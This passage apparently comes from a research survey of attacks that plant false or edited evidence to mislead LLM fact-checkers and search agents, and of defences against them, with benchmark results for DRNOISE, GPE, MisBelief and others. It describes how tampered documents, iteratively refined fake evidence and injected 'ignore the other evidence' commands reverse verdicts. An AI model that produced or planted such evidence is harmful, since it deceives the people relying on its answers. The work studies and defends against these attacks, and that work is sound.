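The same models could recognise the documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, had all classified as misleading, yet the agents adopted those documents' conclusions. The two tests weren't quite equivalent, since the five models presumably searched a web that didn't contain the planted text. Still, the result suggests that a model may check a statement well when someone presents it as a claim, but much less carefully when it appears as evidence for something else.

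*DRNOISE* (2026) comes closest to showing where a newer model goes wrong. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent can combine several records to work out the answer, such as which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. The attacker adds one ordinary-looking document that directly names a different answer. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

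GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every task, but it stopped searching sooner when the false document was present, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, so that it didn't need to search, it got 91 of 100 tasks right. GPT-5.4 could therefore usually resolve the conflict when it had all the records, and most of its errors in the search condition came from accepting the direct answer too early.

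That result gives some reason to expect a newer verifier to do better than GPT-4o in ADMIT's ten-passage setting, where the verifier already has the clean evidence. But the records in *DRNOISE* fully determine the answer, while a few retrieved passages about a health claim often don't. ADMIT's passages also explain away the evidence against them, which the false documents in *DRNOISE* weren't written to do.

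## Edited documents and invented documents compared in 2026 benchmarks

ADMIT and Fact2Fiction both plant text invented by a language model. An attacker could instead alter a genuine document, as in claim-aligned rewriting. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches on the same claims, with verifiers built on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

GPE stands for GEO Poisoning Evaluation. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means writing web pages so that AI search tools are more likely to find and cite them. The researchers use "poisoning" to mean planting evidence.

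### Six labels, six subjects

The benchmark has 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and common sense. They come from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes, from news outlets, and from official bodies such as the World Health Organization and NASA.

Each claim has one of six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. The first five form a scale from Supported to Refuted. "Uncertain" is the closest to NEI, though it also covers claims on which the evidence strongly conflicts. The claim that Tim Cook steps down as head of Apple in 2026 and then takes over OpenAI, for example, is half true if the evidence supports the first part and contradicts the second. GPE also gives separate labels to 355 such parts, which it calls subclaims.

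A software agent collected the clean evidence in rounds. It searched the open web for text on both sides of each claim, and also searched PolitiFact, Wikipedia, research papers, BBC and NBC news, Reddit and X. After each round it checked what was missing, such as an original source or any evidence for one side, and then searched again or stopped. A language model suggested a label, and human annotators confirmed or changed it after reading the sources. "Clean" means only that no attacker has tampered with the evidence, so a Reddit post in the collection may still be wrong.

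### Invented passages and altered documents

GPE has two kinds of invented evidence. The FakeGPT style, named after an earlier study of fake news written by language models, consists of fluent, persuasive passages that lead to a wrong verdict. The PoisonedRAG style targets a particular wrong label, swapping true with false and mostly true with mostly false. For half-true and uncertain claims, the target is ambiguity. Both styles resemble supporting generation, except that they also attack true claims.

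The edited documents follow the Adaptive Tampering Attack (ATA), which takes real news or institutional material and changes names, quantities, dates or causes that matter to the verdict. ATA is the closest equivalent to claim-aligned rewriting, but it works on documents instead of sentences.

A fourth kind of planted document contains a command to ignore the other evidence, not false information, so the results below leave it out.

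### Accuracy with one, two or three documents replaced

Each verifier received three documents per claim, and the attack replaced none, one, two or all of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of reaching a verdict. Direct asks the model for a single judgement, RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim before deciding, SAFE checks individual facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages.

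The table gives the percentage of claims that received exactly the right label. After the clean result, the three figures in each cell are for the FakeGPT style, the PoisonedRAG style and edited documents, in that order.

| Model and method | Clean | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Direct | 52.7 | 46.1 / 39.3 / 39.2 | 35.3 / 37.9 / 30.4 | 11.6 / 14.7 / 8.8 |
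| DeepSeek, RAFTS | 49.8 | 39.2 / 43.4 / 31.5 | 35.0 / 33.1 / 26.5 | 21.6 / 23.4 / 12.2 |
| DeepSeek, SAFE | 46.2 | 28.8 / 28.4 / 27.1 | 21.2 / 23.0 / 16.6 | 4.7 / 3.4 / 5.6 |
| DeepSeek, STEEL | 52.5 | 39.5 / 38.2 / 30.6 | 35.9 / 32.8 / 22.7 | 17.7 / 19.4 / 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Direct | 50.2 | 46.2 / 37.9 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 29.9 / 33.2 | 4.2 / 8.9 / 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 51.7 | 27.3 / 14.1 / 9.2 | 19.1 / 19.0 / 7.1 | 15.4 / 13.5 / 9.1 |
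| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49.2 | 32.9 / 21.2 / 16.8 | 23.5 / 19.0 / 11.0 | 3.8 / 5.8 / 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 44.2 / 35.9 / 32.9 | 29.0 / 31.7 / 17.1 | 13.8 / 8.2 / 6.3 |

Edited documents lowered accuracy the most in 19 of the 24 comparisons. The clearest exception was GPT-5.4 with a single judgement. When all three documents were replaced, it was right on 18.2% of claims with edited documents, but on only 4.2% and 8.9% with invented ones.

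Even on clean evidence, no method was right much more than half the time, because six labels are hard to tell apart. A verdict of "mostly true" on a true claim counts as an error. GPE therefore also has a score with partial credit. For labels *d* steps apart on the five-step scale, the score is

1 − *d*/4,

so calling a true claim half true earns 0.5. Confusing "uncertain" with any other label earns nothing.

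The next table shows both measures averaged over the eight combinations of model and method. On clean evidence, exact accuracy averages 50.8% and partial credit averages 82.3.

| Documents replaced | Measure | FakeGPT style | PoisonedRAG style | Edited documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Exact accuracy | 38.0 | 32.3 | 28.2 |
| One | Partial credit | 73.0 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| Two | Exact accuracy | 28.2 | 28.3 | 20.6 |
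| Two | Partial credit | 61.5 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| Three | Exact accuracy | 11.6 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Three | Partial credit | 36.1 | 36.2 | 34.9 |

Edited documents lowered accuracy more than invented ones on average, but the difference depended on how much genuine evidence remained. The gap was almost 8 percentage points with two documents replaced and 2 to 3 points with all three replaced, or about 1 point with partial credit. The gap disappeared on subclaims, where average accuracy with full replacement was 24.0% for edited documents, compared with 23.7% and 22.4% for the invented ones.

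One possible reason is that a verifier with a mixed set can compare the documents, and an edited report looks more like the genuine ones than an invented passage does. The verifier can't make that comparison when no genuine documents are left. Accuracy was also so low by then that no attack could lower it much further.

Exact accuracy can overstate the effect of an attack. One edited document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy with RAFTS from 51.7% to 9.2%, but its partial-credit score only fell from 82.5 to 61.4, so many of the new verdicts must have been close to the correct one. RAFTS generates arguments for and against every claim, so a single false document may be enough to move its verdict towards the middle of the scale.

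### What else differs between the two kinds

GPE holds the claims, their labels and the number of documents constant, and it gives every verifier the same evidence without using a retriever. The advantage of edited documents therefore can't come from their being easier to find, which was the likely reason for rewriting's small lead on FEVER.

The difference between edited and invented documents may still come from something other than the editing. An edited document keeps the style and apparent origin of a real one, while an invented passage lacks a publisher's reputation. Some of the clean documents may be published fact-checks, since the agent searched PolitiFact. Reversing a fact-check's conclusion would turn strong evidence for the right verdict into strong evidence against it. To separate the effect of editing from the effect of a trusted source, the experiment would need invented passages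 with the same publishers' names and about the same length.

The attacks also have different aims. A PoisonedRAG-style passage is meant to reverse the verdict on a true or false claim, whereas an edit only has to make the document inconsistent with the right label. Exact accuracy counts a small shift in the verdict the same as a complete reversal, and GPE does not report how often each attack produced its target label.

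It is also unclear how many edits changed the decisive fact, and *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much this can matter. A small Llama model answered questions from retrieved passages, drawn partly from FEVER's evidence, that Fasolino had first altered with fixed rules. The rules swapped names, swapped numbers or inserted a negation. An earlier version of the paper had ranked the three rules by the damage they did. For the new version, Fasolino logged every edit and found that the software often had nothing to change. When it was supposed to alter all three passages, it did so in 37% of cases for negations, 29% for names and only 6% for numbers.

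Fasolino withdrew the ranking because the rules had delivered different amounts of false text. Grouping the results by the number of passages actually altered gave a much clearer pattern. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with clean passages, it got 0.4% wrong when no passage was altered, 35.7% when one was, 54.0% when two were and 72.0% when three were.

A language model can edit more flexibly than a fixed rule, so the problem is probably smaller in GPE. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some verdicts stayed the same after full replacement because the attack had failed to alter part of the claim's evidence. If many edits failed, the benchmark understates the effect of successful edits. Invented passages can also be unconvincing, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

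The team ran each configuration once. With 638 claims, an accuracy near 40% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so chance could explain the smaller differences, such as edited documents' 0.1-point lead over the PoisonedRAG style when DeepSeek made a single judgement and one document was replaced. The differences went in the same direction across methods, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

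### The original Adaptive Tampering Attack

The attack comes from *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, which Wang, He and colleagues published in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference in April 2026, three months before GPE. Five people worked on both papers.

The tampering attack was designed to be hard to detect. A language model works out several ways to falsify material on a given subject, picks one at random and applies it to a genuine document. The resulting documents vary more than PoisonedRAG's and stay closer to real text. PoisonedRAG's documents all support the same false answer, so they resemble one another, and a filter can look for that resemblance.

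The experiments tested question answering, not fact-checking. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers with no defence, first for PoisonedRAG and then for edited documents.

| Questions | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (MediNote) | 97.0 / 78.7 | 96.4 / 72.1 | 82.9 / 61.2 |
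| Finance (Finance Alpaca) | 99.2 / 84.4 | 99.6 / 91.9 | 75.6 / 89.2 |
| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 86.5 / 87.8 | 91.5 / 88.1 | 82.4 / 85.7 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 64.2 / 62.5 | 64.0 / 62.5 | 61.3 / 63.5 |

Edited documents did less damage than invented ones in eight of the twelve comparisons, and much less on clinical notes. The two attacks did nearly equal damage on the two general-knowledge datasets. GPE's ranking of the attacks therefore doesn't always hold.

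Differences in what the edits target may explain the reversal. Wang, He and colleagues altered their documents in advance and acknowledge that the changes may not address a particular question, while PoisonedRAG writes its documents for each question. The edits in GPE target facts that bear directly on the claim. An attacker who edits a document without knowing which fact will matter can easily change the wrong one.

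The edited documents were harder to detect than PoisonedRAG's text, as intended. The paper's filter rates the reliability of each source from 0 to 1. On clinical notes, sources that planted edited documents averaged 0.287, compared with 0.018 for those that planted PoisonedRAG's text. Genuine sources still scored 0.818 or more.

### Invented evidence revised in rounds

GPE's invented passages may also have been weaker than they could have been. MisBelief, the benchmark in *The Facade of Truth*, shows how much revision can strengthen invented evidence. It contains invented evidence at several stages of refinement, but no edited documents.

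The researchers took 200 news articles from each of eight subject areas, including health, sport and politics. GPT-4.1 wrote three false claims from each article, for a total of 4,800. One claim was easy to spot, one mixed true and false details, and one "hard" claim stayed close to the article but subtly distorted it.

GPT-4.1 then played three roles. A planner wrote three short social media comments implying that the claim was true. For up to five rounds, a reviewer assessed how authentic each comment seemed and a refiner rewrote it in response.

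One false claim is that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and the internet across Latin America. A first draft of the invented evidence for it was a remark from someone expecting to be offline that day. After three rounds of refinement, it had become a report of a segment on Chile's national broadcaster in which local astronomers explained the risk. Across the benchmark, the share of evidence naming one of five major news outlets rose from 0.8% to 26.5% in three rounds. Refinement thus gives invented text some of the authority that an edited news report already has from its source.

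The tested model reads a claim with its three pieces of evidence and gives a belief score from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). All the claims are false, so lower scores are better. For accuracy, any score of 3 or below counts as correct. The table shows results for the hard claims.

| Model | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy, first drafts | Accuracy, three rounds | Relative drop | Belief score, before and after |
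|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 99.0% | 25.6% | 73.1% | 1.94 → 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.9% | 93.1% | 19.6% | 77.0% | 2.39 → 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% | 61.1% | 2.00 → 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.6% | 98.0% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 1.90 → 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9% | 86.1% | 16.8% | 82.5% | 2.56 → 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo | 95.5% | 94.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% | 2.03 → 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 97.9% | 95.5% | 55.0% | 43.8% | 2.09 → 3.36 |

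The relative drop compares accuracy after three rounds with accuracy without evidence. For GPT-5 it is

(95.3 − 25.6) / 95.3 ≈ 73.1%.

The drops range from 43.8% to 82.5%, both for Qwen models. Turning on reasoning made Qwen-turbo much easier to mislead. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model builds on the premises it receives, so coherent false evidence misleads it more. ADMIT's results had also given little reason to think that reasoning protects a verifier.

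A score of 3 is neutral, so the measure counts an undecided model as correct, whereas Fact2Fiction's broader measure of wrong verdicts counts it as wrong. The cut-off can also give models with similar average scores very different accuracies. Llama3-8B and Qwen-turbo without reasoning ended with belief scores of 3.39 and 3.36, but their accuracies were 35% and 55%.

MisBelief is also a severe test because the models are given no genuine evidence alongside the fabricated text, and the hard claims often depend on a detail that only the original article would settle. A smaller test used 250 false claims from existing collections, all of which GPT-4.1 had identified as false. GPT-5's accuracy on these fell from 96.0% to 57.2% after three rounds, a large loss but much smaller than in the main test. The main test also has no true claims, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect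 score.

Two misinformation specialists also found the refined text fairly convincing. They rated 200 pieces of it for credibility without looking anything up, and the average score was 3.79 out of 5.

### Why the results don't line up with FEVER's

Rewriting was only slightly more effective than generation against KGAT on FEVER's Refuted claims. Altered text also had a slight lead in GPE's averages, but the experiments measure different things.

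| | Abdelnabi and Fritz | GPE | MisBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Rewritten or generated sentences | Edited or invented documents | Invented evidence only |
| Genuine evidence | Stays in the repository | Partly or wholly replaced | None supplied |
| Retrieval | The retriever must select the planted text | Verifier receives the documents directly | Model receives the evidence directly |
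| Claims | Refuted, plus NEI for generation | All six labels | False only |
| Counted as correct | The right one of three verdicts | The right one of six labels | Belief score of 3 or below |

GPE with one or two documents replaced is the closest match to Abdelnabi and Fritz's work, because some genuine evidence remains. Each planted document still replaces a clean one, so part of the loss may come from missing evidence. Du and colleagues measured that effect on FEVER with a random-sentence control, but GPE has no equivalent control.

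MisBelief does not directly address editing, but it shows how much refinement can matter. Its first drafts and refined evidence are both invented and support the same claims, yet GPT-5's accuracy was 73 points lower with the refined versions. That gap is many times larger than the average difference between edited and invented documents in GPE. A ranking of the two methods may therefore depend mostly on how much work went into each text. A fair comparison would give both methods the same target verdict, apparent sources and number of revisions, and none of these experiments does so.

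## Defences tested against planted evidence

Most tests of defences against planted evidence come from researchers checking whether their own attacks would survive. They took the defences from earlier work and rarely adapted them to the new attack. A defence's failure in one of these tests is therefore stronger evidence against the particular filter or voting rule than against the idea behind it.

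### Rewording the claim

An attacker usually prepares text for one wording of a claim. If the fact-checker rewords the claim before searching, the planted text may match it less closely and drop out of the top few results.

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this on rewriting, camouflaging and supporting generation. For each claim, they used the paraphrase that scored as most relevant to the original. About 70% of the claims remained after exclusions. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

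| Attack | Correct label | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-aligned rewriting, verifier version | Refuted | 40.5 | 39.1 |
| Claim-aligned rewriting, retriever version | Refuted | 45.0 | 42.8 |
| Camouflaging by paraphrase | Supported | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| Camouflaging by paraphrase | Refuted | 56.7 | 53.7 |

Rewording the claim gave no protection against planting, and KGAT did slightly worse with reworded claims. Rewording helped a little with true claims when the attacker had camouflaged the evidence. That attack picks the paraphrase of the evidence that the retriever ranks lowest for the original claim, so a reworded claim may retrieve some of the hidden evidence.

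This was a mild test because the paraphrases stayed as close to the original claims as possible. For example, one changed the claim that Tilda Swinton is a vegan to "There is a person named Tilda Swinton who is a vegan." A defender could reword claims more heavily, but might then end up checking a different claim.

He and colleagues also had DEFAME and InFact check reworded claims, with planted text equal to 1% of the clean documents. Fact2Fiction's success rate fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. On DEFAME, the share of verdicts that were wrong in any way stayed at about 56%, so more undecided verdicts offset the few saved from reversal. InFact's wrong verdicts fell from 65.3% to 59.9%. It retrieved as much planted text as before, so better retrieval can't explain that gain, and some of it may be variation between runs.

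Finding planted text doesn't depend much on its exact wording because it is about the same subject as the claim. ADMIT adds likely search questions to its passages to make them easier to find. When Wu and colleagues left the questions out, four retrievers still found 77% of the passages on average, down from 92%.

### Looking for signs of fabrication in the text

Some filters look for unnatural language. They measure a text's perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts its words:

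perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(word *i* | the words before it))

Here *N* is the number of words. Garbled text has high perplexity, and a passage with a command in the middle may too, so a filter can discard any text above a threshold. But there is no reason to expect fluent false statements to have high perplexity. He and colleagues compared the perplexity of Fact2Fiction's text with that of genuine evidence and found that the two ranges overlapped substantially.

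A classifier trained on examples of fake news does not rely on odd language to flag a passage. Wu and colleagues tested one, FakeWatch, on 2,000 ADMIT passages and 2,000 clean ones. It flagged 53 of the planted passages and 2 of the clean ones, so 96% of its flags were correct, but it missed more than 97% of the planted passages. FakeWatch was trained on election news, and Wu and colleagues did not retrain it for encyclopaedic, scientific or medical claims, so a specialised classifier might do better.

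Planted text varies, which makes it hard to write a fixed rule against it. Wu and colleagues had several language models write arguments that KFC has no store in Kentucky. One wrote that the stores were a marketing campaign, another wrote a breaking-news report with a quotation from the chief executive, and a third cited a state regulation.

Wu and colleagues also tried fifteen general-purpose anomaly detectors on 100 planted and 100 clean FEVER passages. These detectors look for items that differ from the rest of a collection. The best one was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure slightly overstates the detector's accuracy, because it is the highest of fifteen scores on the same small sample.

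When planted text is rare, a detector can also have high accuracy while missing it. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes tests of an agent that looks for planted documents. Each run of 100 samples contains about 15 planted ones, so a detector that labelled every sample clean would be about 85% accurate without catching any of them.

The imbalance in a real repository is far greater. Five planted passages among FEVER's 5.4 million are fewer than one in a million. FakeWatch wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean passages, but at that rate it would flag about 5,400 genuine passages across the whole repository. It makes more sense to filter the retrieved passages, where planted text is much more common.

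Short texts are also hard to score. In *Trustworthy RAG*, about 70% of the agent's factuality scores for claims of 8 to 12 words were 0.5, which is inconclusive, so the researchers had to lengthen the texts to 30 or 40 words. A single planted sentence may also be too short for a detector to score conclusively.

### Looking for passages that resemble one another

An attacker who plants many passages for one claim tends to repeat the same message. He and colleagues tested a filter that looks for this repetition. For each search, it converts the retrieved passages into embeddings, sorts them into two clusters and treats a tightly packed cluster as suspicious. The table shows the effect without and with the filter at the 1% planting rate, in per cent.

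| System and attack | Planted share of retrieved text | Verdicts reversed | All wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 65.6 → 13.4 | 33.5 → 10.0 | 47.6 → 35.3 |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 64.8 → 46.2 | 42.4 → 26.0 | 55.8 → 47.2 |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 24.7 → 8.9 | 35.8 → 13.9 | 53.6 → 29.6 |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 25.4 → 21.4 | 46.0 → 26.6 | 65.3 → 47.5 |

The filter removed most of PoisonedRAG's text but much less of Fact2Fiction's, probably because Fact2Fiction writes evidence for several different questions about the claim.

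This defence prevented about 40% of the reversals on both systems, so He and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that current defences are ineffective against Fact2Fiction. On DEFAME, however, reversals fell by 16.4 points while undecided verdicts rose by 7.8, so only about half of the improvement consisted of correct verdicts.

The results cover only repositories with planted text, so it is also unknown how much the filter harms fact-checking when nothing has been planted. Genuine reports can resemble one another too, as when many newspapers print the same agency story. If the remaining passages are more varied, the filter could discard the true reports and keep the rest.

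A simpler filter counts the words that two passages share. It did not work well against ADMIT, whose passages overlapped with clean ones about as much as clean passages overlapped with each other.

### Human readers and models that refuse

People have not done much better than software at spotting planted text by reading it. Crowd workers recruited by Du and colleagues caught 23.6% of the machine-written sentences. In *The Facade of Truth*, specialists judged 89.5% of the refined false evidence credible. Their ratings agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.88, so a second reader would probably have missed much of what the first missed. However, they couldn't look anything up, whereas a professional fact-checker would.

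Du and colleagues hoped that better detection of machine-written text, combined with human audits of evidence and its sources, could stop many disinformation campaigns. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* that such detection works only while generated text leaves recognisable traces. Knowing whether a machine wrote a text also doesn't establish whether it is false, because honest publishers use language models too, and people made the false edits in the Croatian Wikipedia.

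Language models could also provide a safeguard by refusing to write the misleading text. Wu and colleagues asked nine models for misleading passages about 800 claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 7% for FEVER claims to 23% for health claims, and the other eight models refused no requests. Newer models may refuse more often. But an attacker needs only one capable model that complies, and anyone can download the weights of several of the eight.

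### Judging passages separately and voting

A single persuasive passage can affect how a verifier reads everything around it. Voting is meant to prevent this. The verifier judges the claim against each passage separately, and the most common verdict wins:

final verdict = the verdict *v* with the most passages for which verdict(claim, passage) = *v*

Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, ten retrieved passages and five planted ones. It made the attack more successful on all four benchmarks, raising the mean success rate by 21.3 points, from about 68% to 89%.

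An invented example shows how this can happen. The false claim is that a city's bridge is older than its tunnel.

| Passages | Content | Verdict from one passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 planted | The bridge is older than the tunnel | Supported |
| 2 clean | The bridge opened in 1932 | NEI |
| 2 clean | The tunnel opened in 1908 | NEI |
| 1 clean | The tunnel was 24 years old when the bridge opened | Refuted |

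The count is five for Supported, four for NEI and one for Refuted, so the attacker wins. A verifier that read all ten passages together could have compared the two dates and seen that the claim was false. Wu and colleagues suggest that the vote fails because a clean passage often contains only part of the answer, whereas an ADMIT passage is written to settle the claim.

Voting also had little chance of passing this test, because an attacker who plants five of the ten passages already has half the votes, and the defender can at best tie. With two planted passages and a similar mixture of clean ones, the count might be two for Supported, two for Refuted and six for NEI. Voting would then stop the false verdict, although the fact-checker would still fail to refute the claim. Wu and colleagues tested voting only with five planted passages, so their result doesn't show how it performs against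 a smaller attack.

Two variants lowered the attack's success rate but did not prevent the attack. In one, software sorts the ten passages into three groups by their wording, and each group gets one vote. In the bridge example, this sorting could put the two opening dates in the same group, where the verifier can compare them. It could also put the planted passages together, which would leave them with one vote out of three.

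In the other variant, the language model also writes a passage from its own knowledge and adds it to the retrieved ones. The software groups all the passages, the model gives each group a verdict and a confidence score, and the verdict with the highest score becomes the final one. The model's own knowledge can therefore affect the result, but it is least useful for obscure or recent claims. Firmly worded planted passages may also receive high confidence.

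### Guarantees against a limited number of planted passages

Voting can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the planted text contains, which no filter can. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents one such method, RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has a language model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers so as to limit the influence of any one of them. A few planted passages can then affect only a few of the answers.

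RobustRAG is designed for answers in free text, which are difficult to combine. A fact-checker has only three verdicts, so a plain vote is enough to show the principle. Suppose that *a* groups return the leading verdict on clean evidence, *b* groups return the runner-up, and the attacker controls *t* groups. At worst, each of those groups takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. The verdict is safe if

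*a* − *t* > *b* + *t*, or *a* − *b* > 2*t*.

Suppose there are ten groups of one passage each, and the clean vote is eight for Refuted, one for Supported and one for NEI, a margin of seven. Three planted passages can't change the outcome, because Refuted would still win by five votes to four, but four planted passages could.

The guarantee depends on the number of planted passages that the retriever returns, and in the ADMIT and Fact2Fiction experiments that number often exceeded any possible limit. With five planted passages among ten, the margin would have to exceed ten votes, which is impossible. At the 8% planting rate, Fact2Fiction supplied 95% of the text that DEFAME retrieved.

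The method also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct. In the bridge example, most clean passages lead to NEI when read alone, so a vote on clean evidence would give NEI, and the method would protect that unhelpful verdict as firmly as a correct one.

Larger groups would help the verifier combine facts, but they leave fewer votes. A vote over ten single passages can withstand at most four planted passages, and only if the clean vote is almost unanimous. A vote over five groups of two can withstand at most two planted passages.

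The method looks most useful against an attacker who can plant only one passage, which was enough to reverse GPT-4o's verdict on 44% of FEVER claims. A lead of three votes would prevent such a reversal. The ADMIT experiments don't report how many claims would have that lead, but counting GPT-4o's verdicts on each clean passage would show it.

### Weighing sources

A professional fact-checker asks who published a statement, when, and whether anyone else has independently confirmed it. Most of the experiments, including ADMIT, leave out this information. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend that fact-checking models use it, citing the journalistic rule that a story needs two sources.

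The system in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) looks up the publisher of each retrieved document on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias and factual reliability. If the site has no rating, the system records the publisher's background as missing. Another version searches the web for the publisher's record, has a language model summarise it, and converts the summary into a credibility score between 0 and 1.

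The method should make it harder to plant evidence on a new website. But if it treats publishers without a track record as unreliable, it also discounts honest local sites and specialist blogs, which may be the only genuine sources on an obscure subject. The web search for a publisher's reputation is also open to planting, because little has been written about an unknown publisher and the publisher can fill that gap itself.

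Few studies have directly measured how much weighing sources helps against planted evidence. The closest is a test of a reliability filter with the Adaptive Tampering Attack, in which the filter rated genuine sources well above those that planted edited documents. The filter could separate the sources because some of them had supplied planted documents, so the result may not apply when an attacker alters one page of an otherwise reliable source.

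Weighting sources by trust can even help an attacker who rewrites a trusted page. Suppose a fact-checker gives Wikipedia a weight of 0.9, a regional newspaper 0.6 and an unknown website 0.2, then adds up the weights of the sources for and against a false claim.

| Attack | Weight for Supported | Weight for Refuted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new pages on unknown websites | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | Refuted |
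| Wikipedia's sentence rewritten | 0.9 | 0.6 | Supported |

With equal weights, the rewritten page and the newspaper would have tied. Weighting them by reputation breaks the tie in favour of the false statement, because the publisher's reputation doesn't change when someone edits a sentence. Edited documents in GPE have the same advantage, since they keep the apparent origin of the genuine ones.

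Independent confirmation is a better defence against rewriting, because the attacker would have to alter several publishers' pages. But many websites copy from Wikipedia or from one another, so ten pages may amount to one source. When Wang and colleagues built the GPE benchmark, they instructed the agent that collected the evidence to avoid retellings from the same origin. They also linked the claims, documents and publishers in a graph, which shows when several claims depend on the same page. Every document comes with its publisher, web address and publication time, so other researchers could use GPE to test whether weighing sources protects against edited pages.

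A fact-checker could also compare a page with its earlier versions to find recent changes, but it would still need another source to tell an update from a falsification.

A system that weighs sources also has to distinguish the publisher of a text from the names mentioned in it. The refined evidence in *The Facade of Truth* imitates the style of credible journalism, and such a text could also attribute its story to a real news outlet. A verifier that reads only the text might trust it as if that outlet had published it, while the web address would show that the outlet had not.

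### Checking the planted text's other details

Text generated by language models contains invented details that make it sound natural, and these details can include errors unrelated to the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz propose using such errors in a method they call circular fact-checking. The system checks each of the other statements in the retrieved evidence as a new claim, then combines the results to judge how plausible the evidence is.

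Their *Soul Food* example shows how it could work. The three planted sentences agree that Columbia Pictures released the film but disagree about when.

| Sentence | Release date | Other detail to check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1997 | Kenneth "Babyface" Edmonds was one of the producers |
| Planted | 30 November 2004 | It was a release on VHS |
| Planted | 4 December 2009 | The film is a prequel to *The Divergent Series* |
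| Planted | 12 December 2012 | The film belongs to a Jim Henson Company production |

A film can't have its first release on three different dates, so if the planted sentences all refer to the original release, at least two of them are unreliable. The system could then check the other details against other pages. A page about the *Divergent* films would not list *Soul Food* as a prequel, while a page about Edmonds might well confirm that he produced it. This evidence would favour the genuine sentence, even though three of the four sentences name the wrong studio.

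Abdelnabi and Fritz did not build or test such a system. Checking three details in each of five sentences would add fifteen searches and verdicts to every claim. These checks would draw on the same repository, so an attacker who had planted enough text could influence them too. In a data void, there might be nothing to check the details against.

The method would also depend on how the attacker wrote the text. Fact2Fiction plans its false answers together so that they don't contradict one another, which removes the easiest warning sign. A careful edit is even harder to catch. The automatic rewrite of the Telemundo sentence changed the names of the network's owners, which a second check could reveal. The human edit changed only "Spanish" to "English", so every other detail on the page remained true, and checking those details would make the false sentence look more trustworthy.

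### Warning the verifier about the evidence's purpose

*The Facade of Truth* tests a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A separate language model, called the analyst, reads each piece of evidence and describes what it seems intended to make the reader believe, including any misleading framing, but does not check the facts. The verifier then reads this description followed by the evidence.

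They tested it on four models with evidence refined over three rounds. The table gives the average belief scores for the hardest false claims, on a scale from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief).

| Model | No evidence | False evidence, no warning | GPT-4.1 as analyst | GPT-5 as analyst | Qwen2.5-72B as analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
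| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Warnings from GPT-4.1 undid 56% to 67% of the increase in belief that the false evidence had caused. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B undid only 20% to 30% and left every average belief score above the neutral 3. Across all difficulty levels, GPT-4.1's warnings lowered belief by an average of 31.8%, and Qwen's by 11.0%.

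GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, and the researchers suggest that a model may be especially good at recognising deceptive patterns like its own. If so, a defender could expect worse results than GPT-4.1's, because they wouldn't know which model an attacker had used. GPT-5 is the more capable model, but its warnings worked less well.

The main results have a serious gap because they cover only false claims. A warning that made the verifier discount all evidence would do well in this test but would also lead it to reject true claims.

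The researchers' check that intent is recognisable doesn't rule this out. They asked GPT-5 whether each piece of false evidence supported its claim directly, supported it indirectly or opposed it, and it classified about 99% as supporting the claim. But genuine evidence for a true claim supports it too, so the result shows that GPT-5 can recognise whether a text supports a claim, without showing that it can tell deception from honest support. A fairer test would add descriptions from the same analyst to genuine evidence for true claims and measure how much belief in those claims fell.

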